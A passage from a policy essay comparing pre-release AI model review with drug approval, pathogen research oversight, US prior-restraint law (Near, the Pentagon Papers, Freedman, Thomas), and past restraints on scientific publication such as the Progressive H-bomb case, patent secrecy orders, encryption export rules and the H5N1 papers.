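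The committee saw three projects in about five years, which could mean that very few scientists proposed dangerous work, that some put off proposing it, or that funders failed to recognise it. In any of these cases, the committee's judgement mattered less than that of the officials who decided which projects it saw.

A broader policy was due to take over on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy. The office missed that deadline in early September, leaving scientists without finished rules for ending the suspension. Writing the criteria for lifting a pause takes much longer than imposing one, as Anthropic's customers also found in 2026.

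### What carries over to AI

A drug company applies to sell one substance, at a stated dose, for a stated disease. Its trial measures a definite outcome, such as how many patients survive, and the substance sold years later is the same one that patients took in the trial. An AI model has no such list of uses, and its provider can change the filters or instructions around it within hours. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach that such changes can greatly alter how the model behaves. A drug-style trial of a frontier model would therefore take years, and its results would apply to a product that no longer existed.

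Delay also does proportionally more harm to an AI model than to a drug. If a model leads its rivals for six months before something better replaces it, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time. The same wait uses up a much smaller share of a drug's patent protection, which lasts far longer.

Some of the medical experience is still useful. Thalidomide injured Americans during unsupervised testing, which strengthens the case for inspecting how developers test their models. The drug fees of 1992 suggest that reviewers can work faster if there is funding for enough of them and they have a deadline. Vioxx is a reason to keep collecting reports of harm after approval, without relying on victims to come forward. The pathogen committee is a warning about the American framework for AI, in which a secret threshold determines which models officials examine closely.

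AI reviewers could also avoid the ethics boards' mistake by recording from the start what they delayed, why, and what they expected to happen without the delay. They could often check those predictions fairly soon, because open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones, and reviewers could see what people do with an equivalent model that nobody held back. The comparison would be rough, because the world would have had time to prepare. But Wardell made the same kind of comparison between Britain and the United States, and he had to wait a decade for his data.

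## Why courts distrust restraint before publication

American courts allow regulators to require approval of drugs before they are sold, but are far more suspicious when officials decide in advance what people may say or print.

A prior restraint is usually a licensing system or an injunction. A licensing system requires anyone who wants to publish to get an official's permission first. With an injunction, a judge orders a particular person not to publish something and can punish disobedience as contempt of court. In the United States, if the government fails to get an injunction against an article, it may still be able to prosecute the people who publish it.

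### Press licensing in England

English rulers began to control printing soon after it arrived. Justice Pierce Butler recounted the history in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Court of Star Chamber, which answered to the Crown, limited the number of printers and how many presses each could own. It also banned new publications that its licensers had not approved. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and then adopted much the same licensing rules.

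The poet John Milton attacked the licensing of books in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet he published without a licence. He expected licensers to be ignorant or lazy, because nobody capable would want to spend his days reading everything others hoped to print. He also argued that licensing would discourage serious scholars and fail to keep out bad ideas, which could spread without books. He thought people found the truth by comparing it with error, so they needed to encounter both. But he accepted that the authorities could destroy a harmful book after publication, and he would not have tolerated Catholic writing.

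England's Printing Act of 1662 required printers to submit every work to an official, who could suppress anything he found "heretical, seditious, schismatical, or offensive", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The system lapsed in the mid-1690s, and Parliament never revived it.

The jurist William Blackstone drew on this history in 1769 when he wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". Under this definition, a person who published something illegal could still be punished afterward. Blackstone objected to licensing because it made one man the judge of every disputed question in learning, religion and government.

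Blackstone's definition of press freedom leaves a large gap, because a government could abolish licensing and then imprison people for harmless publications. Thomas Cooley, a nineteenth-century American judge, warned that press freedom would then become "a mockery and a delusion". American courts eventually limited punishment after publication too, but they kept Blackstone's special hostility to restraint before publication.

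### Near v. Minnesota and the wartime exception

In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near and Howard Guilford published nine issues of the Saturday Press, a Minneapolis newspaper. They claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, that the police chief took part in graft, and that other officials did nothing. Much of the writing was crudely antisemitic. Gunmen shot Guilford after the first issue. The police chief stopped newsstands from selling the paper, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*.

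The county attorney, one of the paper's targets, then used a 1925 Minnesota law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge banned the existing issues and all future ones before hearing from the defence, and later made the ban permanent. Anyone who broke it could be fined $1,000 or jailed for a year. The state did not have to prove that anything in the paper was false. Near's only defence was to prove that his charges were true and published with good motives and for justifiable ends.

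The Supreme Court ruled for Near, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the Minnesota procedure "the essence of censorship". He reasoned that if a legislature could make a publisher justify himself to a judge, it could also make him justify each issue to an official before printing it. Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel.

*Near* left a strong general rule with some exceptions. Hughes thought a wartime government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. None of these exceptions applied to the Saturday Press, so his remarks about them did not bind later courts, but judges have used them as a starting point ever since.

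Restraint is easy to defend in the troopship example because punishing an editor afterward can't undo the soldiers' deaths, and the public can debate a war without knowing which day a ship leaves. Review before release is also most valuable in such cases.

Butler and the other dissenters thought the majority had misread Blackstone. He was writing about licensers with arbitrary power over everything people printed, whereas the Minnesota judge had acted against one newspaper, after it had published nine issues. Butler also complained that libel law offered no protection against an "insolvent publisher" who kept making false accusations. The majority had no real solution to this judgment-proof problem. Hughes accepted that scandal could cause harm, but thought a power to prevent publication would cause more.

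### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a study of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. It ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the New York Times Co. v. United States Case*. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department economist who had turned against the war, copied it. The New York Times studied the classified material in secret for about three months and began publishing articles about it on 13 June 1971.

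The government went to court, and on 15 June a judge temporarily ordered the Times to stop publishing its series. The Washington Post began its own articles on 18 June, and an appeals court stopped it the next day. The Supreme Court ended both restraints on 30 June, after 15 days for the Times and about 11 for the Post. The Times resumed its series in its 1 July edition, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

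In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a main opinion of only three paragraphs, the Court repeated that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and found that the government had not overcome it. The Court did not explain there what would have been enough, and each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion on that question.

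| Justice | Vote | When a court may stop publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and Douglas | For the newspapers | Never, when the restraint is on news |
| Brennan | For the newspapers | When the government proves that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart | For the newspapers | When disclosure will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people |
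| White | For the newspapers | When the government meets a very heavy burden, which a narrow law passed by Congress might make easier |
| Marshall | For the newspapers | Not when Congress has refused to give the government that power |
| Harlan | Against | When the matter falls within the president's power over foreign relations and the responsible cabinet secretary has personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm |
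| Burger | Against | Undecided; he wanted the trial court to finish its work first |
| Blackmun | Against | When the government's narrow right to prevent publication outweighs the press's broad right to publish; he wanted a fuller trial to develop the standard |

Brennan's test is stricter than Stewart's, though the two look alike. Brennan would not allow even a temporary order blocking publication while judges studied the documents, unless the government had already made its case. He also thought that, even in peacetime, the government might be able to block information that would start a nuclear war. Harlan was at the other extreme. He would have had judges check who had decided that publication was dangerous and what the decision was about, but not whether the danger was real.

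White's opinion shows how far the law separates restraint from punishment. He had examined the most sensitive documents and was confident that publishing them would do substantial damage to public interests, but he still voted to let the newspapers publish. He added that he would have "no difficulty" upholding criminal convictions on facts that did not justify an injunction.

The result depended partly on the lack of a statute. The government relied on the president's own constitutional powers, not on a law authorising an injunction. Marshall pointed out that Congress had rejected proposals to control such publications in 1917 and 1957. White and Stewart also gave weight to the absence of legislation. If Congress had passed a narrow law, two of these three might have joined the dissenters and changed the outcome.

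The dissenters complained about haste. Harlan noted that the justices received the briefs less than two hours before the argument on 26 June. Burger said that no judge in any of the courts knew all the facts, and he thought a newspaper that had spent three months with the documents could have waited a little longer. That is a reasonable complaint about the quality of the decision, but more time for the judges would also have meant a longer ban. If the ban turned out to be unjustified, the delay would have harmed only the newspapers and their readers.

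White observed that secrecy would also have kept a ruling for the government from giving other courts much guidance, because the documents stayed sealed and the opinions could not discuss them. The wartime exception remained available, however, and in 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb (discussed below).

### Freedman's three safeguards

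The newspaper cases were about injunctions, but in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the U.S. Supreme Court considered licensing and accepted that a government may sometimes require people to submit their work in advance.

Maryland made cinema owners get a licence from its Board of Censors for every film except newsreels. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, showed a French film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, he was testing the law with a film nobody could object to. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but a court convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court let him challenge the whole scheme, even though he had never applied for a licence.

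Maryland's film censorship law set no deadline for the board. If the board rejected a film, the cinema owner had to sue, persuade the courts that the film was lawful, and keep it off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Few cinema owners would go to court over one film when they could show another, so the censors' decision was often final in practice.

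The justices unanimously reversed the conviction. They did not abolish film licensing, which they had upheld in principle four years earlier, but they required three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court decides must be as brief as possible and only keep things as they are.
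3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Under these rules a censor can delay a film briefly, but only a judge can ban it. Brennan's opinion did not set exact time limits, but he cited with approval a New York procedure for obscene books, in which a hearing began one day after the two sides had set out their positions and the judge ruled within two days of its end. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Chicago's administrative review took too long, at 50 to 57 days before any court case.

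Brennan distrusted the censors because "the censor's business is to censor". As evidence, he noted that Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. Those cases show that a board could make clear errors that lasted until someone paid a lawyer to challenge them. They don't show how often the board was wrong, because he cited only three and owners were most likely to appeal obvious mistakes. Freedman's safeguards later became important in lawsuits over export licences for encryption software (discussed below).

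Justice William Douglas, joined by Black, thought the safeguards did not go far enough. He argued that since nobody would tolerate a censor for books or sermons, there should be none for films, however quickly the censor worked.

### Thomas v. Chicago Park District

Chicago required a permit for any event in a public park with more than 50 people. Officials had up to 28 days to decide, could refuse for any of 13 listed reasons, and had to explain a refusal in writing. A group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana got some permits but not others. The group argued that Chicago should have to follow *Freedman* and go to court each time it refused a permit.

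The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Thomas*. Justice Antonin Scalia explained that none of the 13 reasons for denying a permit concerned what a speaker might say, and that footballers and picnickers needed permits too. The city was using permits to share out limited space and protect the parks, and a park open to everyone at once might be less useful for speech.

A licensing rule that ignores content therefore doesn't need Freedman's safeguards. But it still needs reasonably specific standards and effective court review, because an official with too much discretion can favour some speakers and hide the real reason for refusing others. Chicago's ordinance met these requirements. Its critics objected that officials "may" refuse a permit on the listed grounds but don't have to, which would let them waive the rules for groups they like. Scalia replied that courts could deal with a pattern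 of favouritism if one appeared. That remedy is practical for a group that applies every year, but it gives little help to the first group that officials treat unfairly, because no pattern exists yet.

### Why restraint might be worse than punishment

The fullest explanation of the American rule comes from two law professors. Thomas Emerson's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), which Brennan cited in *Freedman*, compared restraint before publication with punishment afterward. Vincent Blasi's *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981) looked for what licensing systems and injunctions have in common.

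Emerson thought a licensor's incentives lead to too many refusals. A prosecutor who wants to punish a publisher has to choose a case, gather evidence and convince a jury, while a licensor can suppress a work just by refusing approval. The licensor also reviews every work, including those no prosecutor would have pursued, and has a professional interest in finding something to suppress. Blasi also expected officials to overuse such powers because using them is easy. FDA officials had a similar incentive to refuse approval.

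Another reason is that the public can't judge speech it never receives. After publication, a jury can look at what the words did, and voters can decide whether the government was hiding something dangerous or merely embarrassing. Before publication, everyone has to guess, and Blasi objected to judging speech in the abstract like this. Scalia similarly wrote in *Thomas* that licensors are likely to overestimate the dangers of controversial speech.

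Delay can also suppress speech, even when the licensor never refuses permission. A licensing system makes lawful work wait for review along with unlawful work, and an article about a candidate is of little use after the election.

John Jeffries (1983) replied in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* that the doctrine lumps together licensing by officials and injunctions by courts, which are very different. He agreed that licensing is dangerous, but he saw much less reason to treat an injunction as worse than a criminal law, because the fear of punishment can also silence people. A vague criminal law threatens everyone who might break it, while an injunction applies only to particular people and needs a judge's approval.

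The threat of punishment can suppress more lawful speech than a licensing board does. Suppose, with invented figures, that distributors have 1,000 films, ten of them illegal to show. A harsh criminal law frightens cinemas into dropping 50 lawful films as well as the illegal ones. A board that examines every film and wrongly refuses 2% of the 990 lawful ones suppresses only about 20. If it wrongly refuses 10%, it suppresses 99. At either error rate, audiences also have to wait for the films the board approves. Which system is better depends on how often the board is wrong, how long it takes, and how much lawful speech people give up for fear of punishment. Emerson and Jeffries did not measure any of these.

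Jeffries's reply is strongest against the argument about public judgement. White expected that the danger of prosecution might keep a responsible newspaper from ever publishing the most sensitive Pentagon documents. If so, the public would know no more about them than if a judge had banned their publication. The argument still holds for publishers willing to take the risk, since their readers get the material even if the publishers later go to prison.

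The argument about incentives applies more strongly to licensing boards than to judges, who have other cases to hear and no professional need to find something to ban. Judges can still get it wrong, as a Minnesota court did in Near's case when it granted a local official's request to stop a newspaper from accusing him and other officials of corruption. Minnesota's supreme court also defended the law by arguing that libel prosecutions did not suppress scandal efficiently, which suggests that the state, at least, expected a ban to silence more speech than the threat of punishment did.

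Delay is the strongest argument against licensing because it affects people who have done nothing wrong. It is also an argument against temporary injunctions, though a weaker one, because a court order delays only one publisher. Fear of prosecution can also delay publication, but then the publisher decides how long to wait.

Jeffries's comparison makes it easy to miss one disadvantage of injunctions. Someone who ignores an injunction usually can't defend himself by arguing that the judge should never have issued it, whereas someone who ignores an unconstitutional licensing law can challenge the law at trial, as Freedman did. The publisher has to obey the injunction during the appeal, so even a mistaken one prevents publication while it is in force.

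On balance, these reasons justify strong suspicion of licensing and somewhat less suspicion of a narrow court order that a judge reviews quickly. The cases don't fully follow that pattern. Maryland could keep its film censors if it added safeguards, but the federal government could not stop newspapers from publishing documents that Justice White thought would do real damage. This is partly because the two governments wanted to suppress different kinds of speech. The Constitution doesn't protect obscene films, whereas American judges have been most anxious to protect criticism of officials.

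### The European approach

The American presumption against prior restraint is unusually strong. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it when the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including national security. It also expressly allows countries to license broadcasters and cinemas. It does not ban prior restraints, although the European Court of Human Rights examines them with particular care because news loses its value quickly.

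The leading case, *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer. English courts stopped two newspapers from reporting his allegations for more than two years, from the summer of 1986 until October 1988. American courts had restrained the New York Times for 15 days. The European judges accepted the first year of the English restraint by 14 votes to 10. They unanimously rejected the rest, because by then a publisher had released the book in the United States and the injunctions could no longer keep its contents secret.

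## Attempts to restrain scientific publication

The *Spycatcher* injunctions failed because the book was published abroad. A scientific finding can also be published abroad, and another scientist can make the same discovery independently.

### The physicists' silence of 1940

By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow, perhaps making a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to keep their measurements away from German scientists. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published its measurements, and others soon did the same.

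A second attempt to restrain publication went better. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of classification that dates Szilard's first withheld paper to February 1940. Later that year, American journal editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, who asked authors to withhold anything that might help a weapons programme, though no law required them to agree.

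The most important withheld result was an American measurement showing that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. The history that Mark and Scher quote suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

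This is probably the best case for scientific secrecy, though it depends on a guess about what the Germans would have done. At least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have thought pure graphite too expensive anyway.

The halt in publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

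### Information that is secret from birth

After the war Congress replaced the physicists' agreement with a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and a new Act kept it in 1954. The category takes in all data on three subjects, except what the government has declassified:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium;
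- the use of that material to produce energy.

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is "born secret", because the definition covers an idea from the moment somebody has it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Disclosing such data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a judge to stop a disclosure in advance.

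Officials rarely had to go to court to restrain scientific publication. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several passages and let officials burn about 3,000 printed copies. Nobody sued, so no court considered whether the restriction was constitutional.

Mark and Scher point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. They suggest only that secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this record. Its effect is hard to establish because plutonium and enriched uranium are very difficult to make, no matter how much a person has read.

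### United States v. Progressive

The born-secret rule finally came before a judge in 1979, in a case over an article in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland read encyclopaedias and government publications, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked in the field. He and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of a debate that concerned them.

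According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), *The Progressive* sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant part was Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

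Both sides asked for more time to collect statements from experts, so Warren held the main hearing on 26 March. He considered appointing his own experts but thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. The Federation of American Scientists, which by Warren's account included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged an out-of-court settlement. Warren offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer as mediators. *The Progressive* declined, and he granted a preliminary injunction, a ban that would last until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

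#### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The magazine argued that a diligent person could find everything in the article in public sources. The government disputed this, and also argued that even if every fact was public, bringing them together could create a danger that had not existed while they were scattered.

Warren accepted both arguments. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and he added that a writer needs expertise to recognise which facts matter and to guess correctly when facts are missing. One of his examples was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. In another, French physicists of the late 1930s left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

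He feared that a "medium size nation" could use the article to avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists.

The idea that combining public facts can add danger is sound, and the modern uplift trials described above test a version of it. It applies less well to Morland's article. If a freelance writer could write it without a security clearance, a government that could afford a hydrogen bomb programme could hire physicists to do the same work. The article might have saved such a government months, but probably not many years. The argument also has no obvious limit, since every good textbook selects and connects public facts. Warren did not say how much danger a new combination must add before a court may suppress it.

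The judge ultimately relied on the "disparity of risk" between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, an error that could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In making this comparison, he did not account for how likely each outcome was.

Warren also applied the legal test with more certainty than his earlier findings supported. He found that the article "could" help a country move faster and "could" materially reduce the time it needed. A few lines later, he found that publication "will" result in "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", the wording Justice Stewart had used in the Pentagon Papers case.

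Warren had stronger grounds for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers case. Those documents were historical, and he could rely on the kind of statute that the government had lacked in 1971. But he also described the harm in that case as little more than embarrassment, while Justice White had considered it more serious.

#### How the injunction collapsed

In May 1979 a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused in June.

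Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who followed the case, wrote an 18-page letter about the bomb to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily, printed it on 16 September, and the government abandoned its case the next day. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), 206 days after the first temporary order. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009).

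The lawsuit probably spread the information faster than the magazine alone would have, since Hansen wrote his letter because of the case. No public evidence shows that any country has used the article. India has since claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea one in 2017, but nothing published connects either country with Morland.

Parker thinks Warren's opinion still offers a precedent for future decisions about classified information. The precedent is weak because a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed Warren's. The born-secret provisions remain law.

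### Secrecy orders on patents

The longest-running American restraint on technical publication, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, has attracted far less attention. An inventor who wants a patent normally tells the public how the invention works in exchange for exclusive rights to it for a limited time. Under the Act, the government can block the disclosure and withhold the patent.

The Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. Some orders only forbid exports, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require the inventor to keep the application in secure storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* points out that the government can impose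 an order on an invention that a private person owns and developed without public money.

The federation also collects the Patent Office's figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
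| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

A video, *Your patent sucks*, reports 6,543 orders in effect in fiscal 2025, including 18 new ones on private inventors. The video is a less reliable source than the Patent Office, but its total fits the trend.

Agencies lifted fewer than 1% of orders in each of these years. The jump in 2024 is less alarming than it looks, because none of the new orders fell on private inventors and about 40% were the mildest kind, which control exports. Private inventors have been affected more in other years. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 orders on private inventors among that year's 85 new orders and called such orders constitutionally suspect. It also noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing them.

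The system has none of the safeguards that *Freedman* required for film censors. An order forbids inventors from describing their own ideas, which they could have done if they had never applied for a patent. This weakens the government's possible defense that applying is voluntary.

Courts have had few chances to decide whether secrecy orders on inventions are constitutional. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had it placed under secrecy orders. The couple sued in 2014, partly on free-speech grounds. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 in December 2015, so no judge had to rule on the question.

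#### What wartime secrecy did

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office made more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) traces what happened to these inventions and the companies that owned them.

Four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one of them could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to be cautious and leave an order in place. Inventors had no right of appeal, and disclosure could bring two years in prison. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

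To see whether the secrets had leaked, Gross looked for new technical terms in the titles of the hidden patents. These terms rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended, so the orders seem to have worked.

The secrecy orders also hindered invention. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting for a while. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Large companies suffered less than small ones, perhaps because they could use a secret invention internally or because secrecy held back their rivals.

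### The 1981 agreement on cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work in cryptography, the study of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The NSA, whose job includes reading other countries' messages, was unhappy to see such work in journals. In 1977 one of its employees, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its conferences might be breaking the arms-export laws. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two privately invented encryption devices, but dropped both orders within months after the inventors complained publicly.

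The agency's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors could send draft papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold something. An author who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee or publish anyway. The only dissenter was George Davida, a computer scientist who had invented one of the two devices. He thought the restraints unnecessary.

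Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seems to have asked for few changes. The physicists of 1940 were a small group with a common enemy, but by the 1980s cryptographers were scattered across many countries, and many thought private citizens should have strong encryption.

In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on new ciphers. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a review copy and put it on the internet. The NSA's arrangement with Xerox was voluntary, and the agency could not enforce it against Gilmore because he had never agreed to it.

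### Encryption code and export licences

Export law gave the government a stronger means of restraining publication. Until the end of 1996, the State Department regulated encryption software as a munition. The Commerce Department then took over regulating most of this software under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules it later used against Anthropic. Posting a program on the internet could count as an export because foreigners could download it, so a researcher might need a licence to share work with colleagues.

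#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that he sent the source code and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992. Officials told him he needed a licence to export them. He sued in 1995, and a federal trial judge in California ruled for him, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's.

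The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher called the regulations a "prepublication licensing scheme" that burdened scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman*. Commerce had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

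Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. She stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, saw source code mainly as a tool for making a computer do something, so he considered it a poor basis for striking down the rules as a whole.

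Later accounts often get this case wrong. The Ninth Circuit judges expressly left open whether object code, the version that a machine runs, is protected speech, since Snuffle did not involve object code. Mark and Scher write that the court found it unprotected. They also write that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court, but it was the court that withdrew its own opinion. On 30 September 1999 the judges voted to rehear the appeal before a larger panel, and their order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) states that the three-judge opinion "is withdrawn". A withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, even within the Ninth Circuit, although lawyers can still cite its reasoning for whatever persuasive value it has.

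The larger panel never ruled. In January 2000 Commerce relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. After more than a decade of dispute, he could publish his code, but there was no binding appeals ruling.

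#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but not the same code in electronic form.

The distinction looks absurd, because anyone can type or scan a printed page. It made only slightly more sense as a way to slow people down.

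A trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that source code mostly performs functions rather than expressing ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations. The ruling is narrower than the *Bernstein* opinion but, unlike that opinion, is still in force. It leaves open how far the government may regulate what source code does.

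American export rules did not keep strong encryption from the rest of the world, because foreign programmers wrote their own and printed American code was legal to export. Since the rules were relaxed, police forces have often complained that encryption hides criminals. It also protects bank transfers and medical records, and nobody has worked out how much the change in rules contributed to either effect.

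### The bird flu papers

In its brief for the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that should not be published, and a dispute of that kind arose in 2011.

H5N1 bird flu has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. Two teams with US government funding, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, investigated whether it could change to spread between people. Each produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

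In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before. It could not enforce the recommendation, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

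Restricting the papers to selected readers proved unworkable, because sharing them with foreigners raised export-control problems and someone would have had to choose several hundred recipients and trust all of them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. Fouchier's now made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result.

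*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the board's announcement, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it.

The Dutch government had actual legal power, and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal because European rules on technology with military uses covered the information. He objected that the rules exempt basic research, but applied under protest and got the licence in late April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over the principle. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the exemption did not apply because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied, since Fouchier had already received his licence and published.

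Requiring a licence to email a paper is about as close as modern science gets to press licensing, but there was little public argument about free speech in this case. Fouchier wanted to publish quickly, which made it easier for the authorities to get him to apply for the licence.

No known outbreak or attack has resulted from either paper. But the board intervened late. The government had funded the experiments without first deciding what it would do if they succeeded, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011. The later system of funding review was intended to move the decision to an earlier stage.

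### The cases compared

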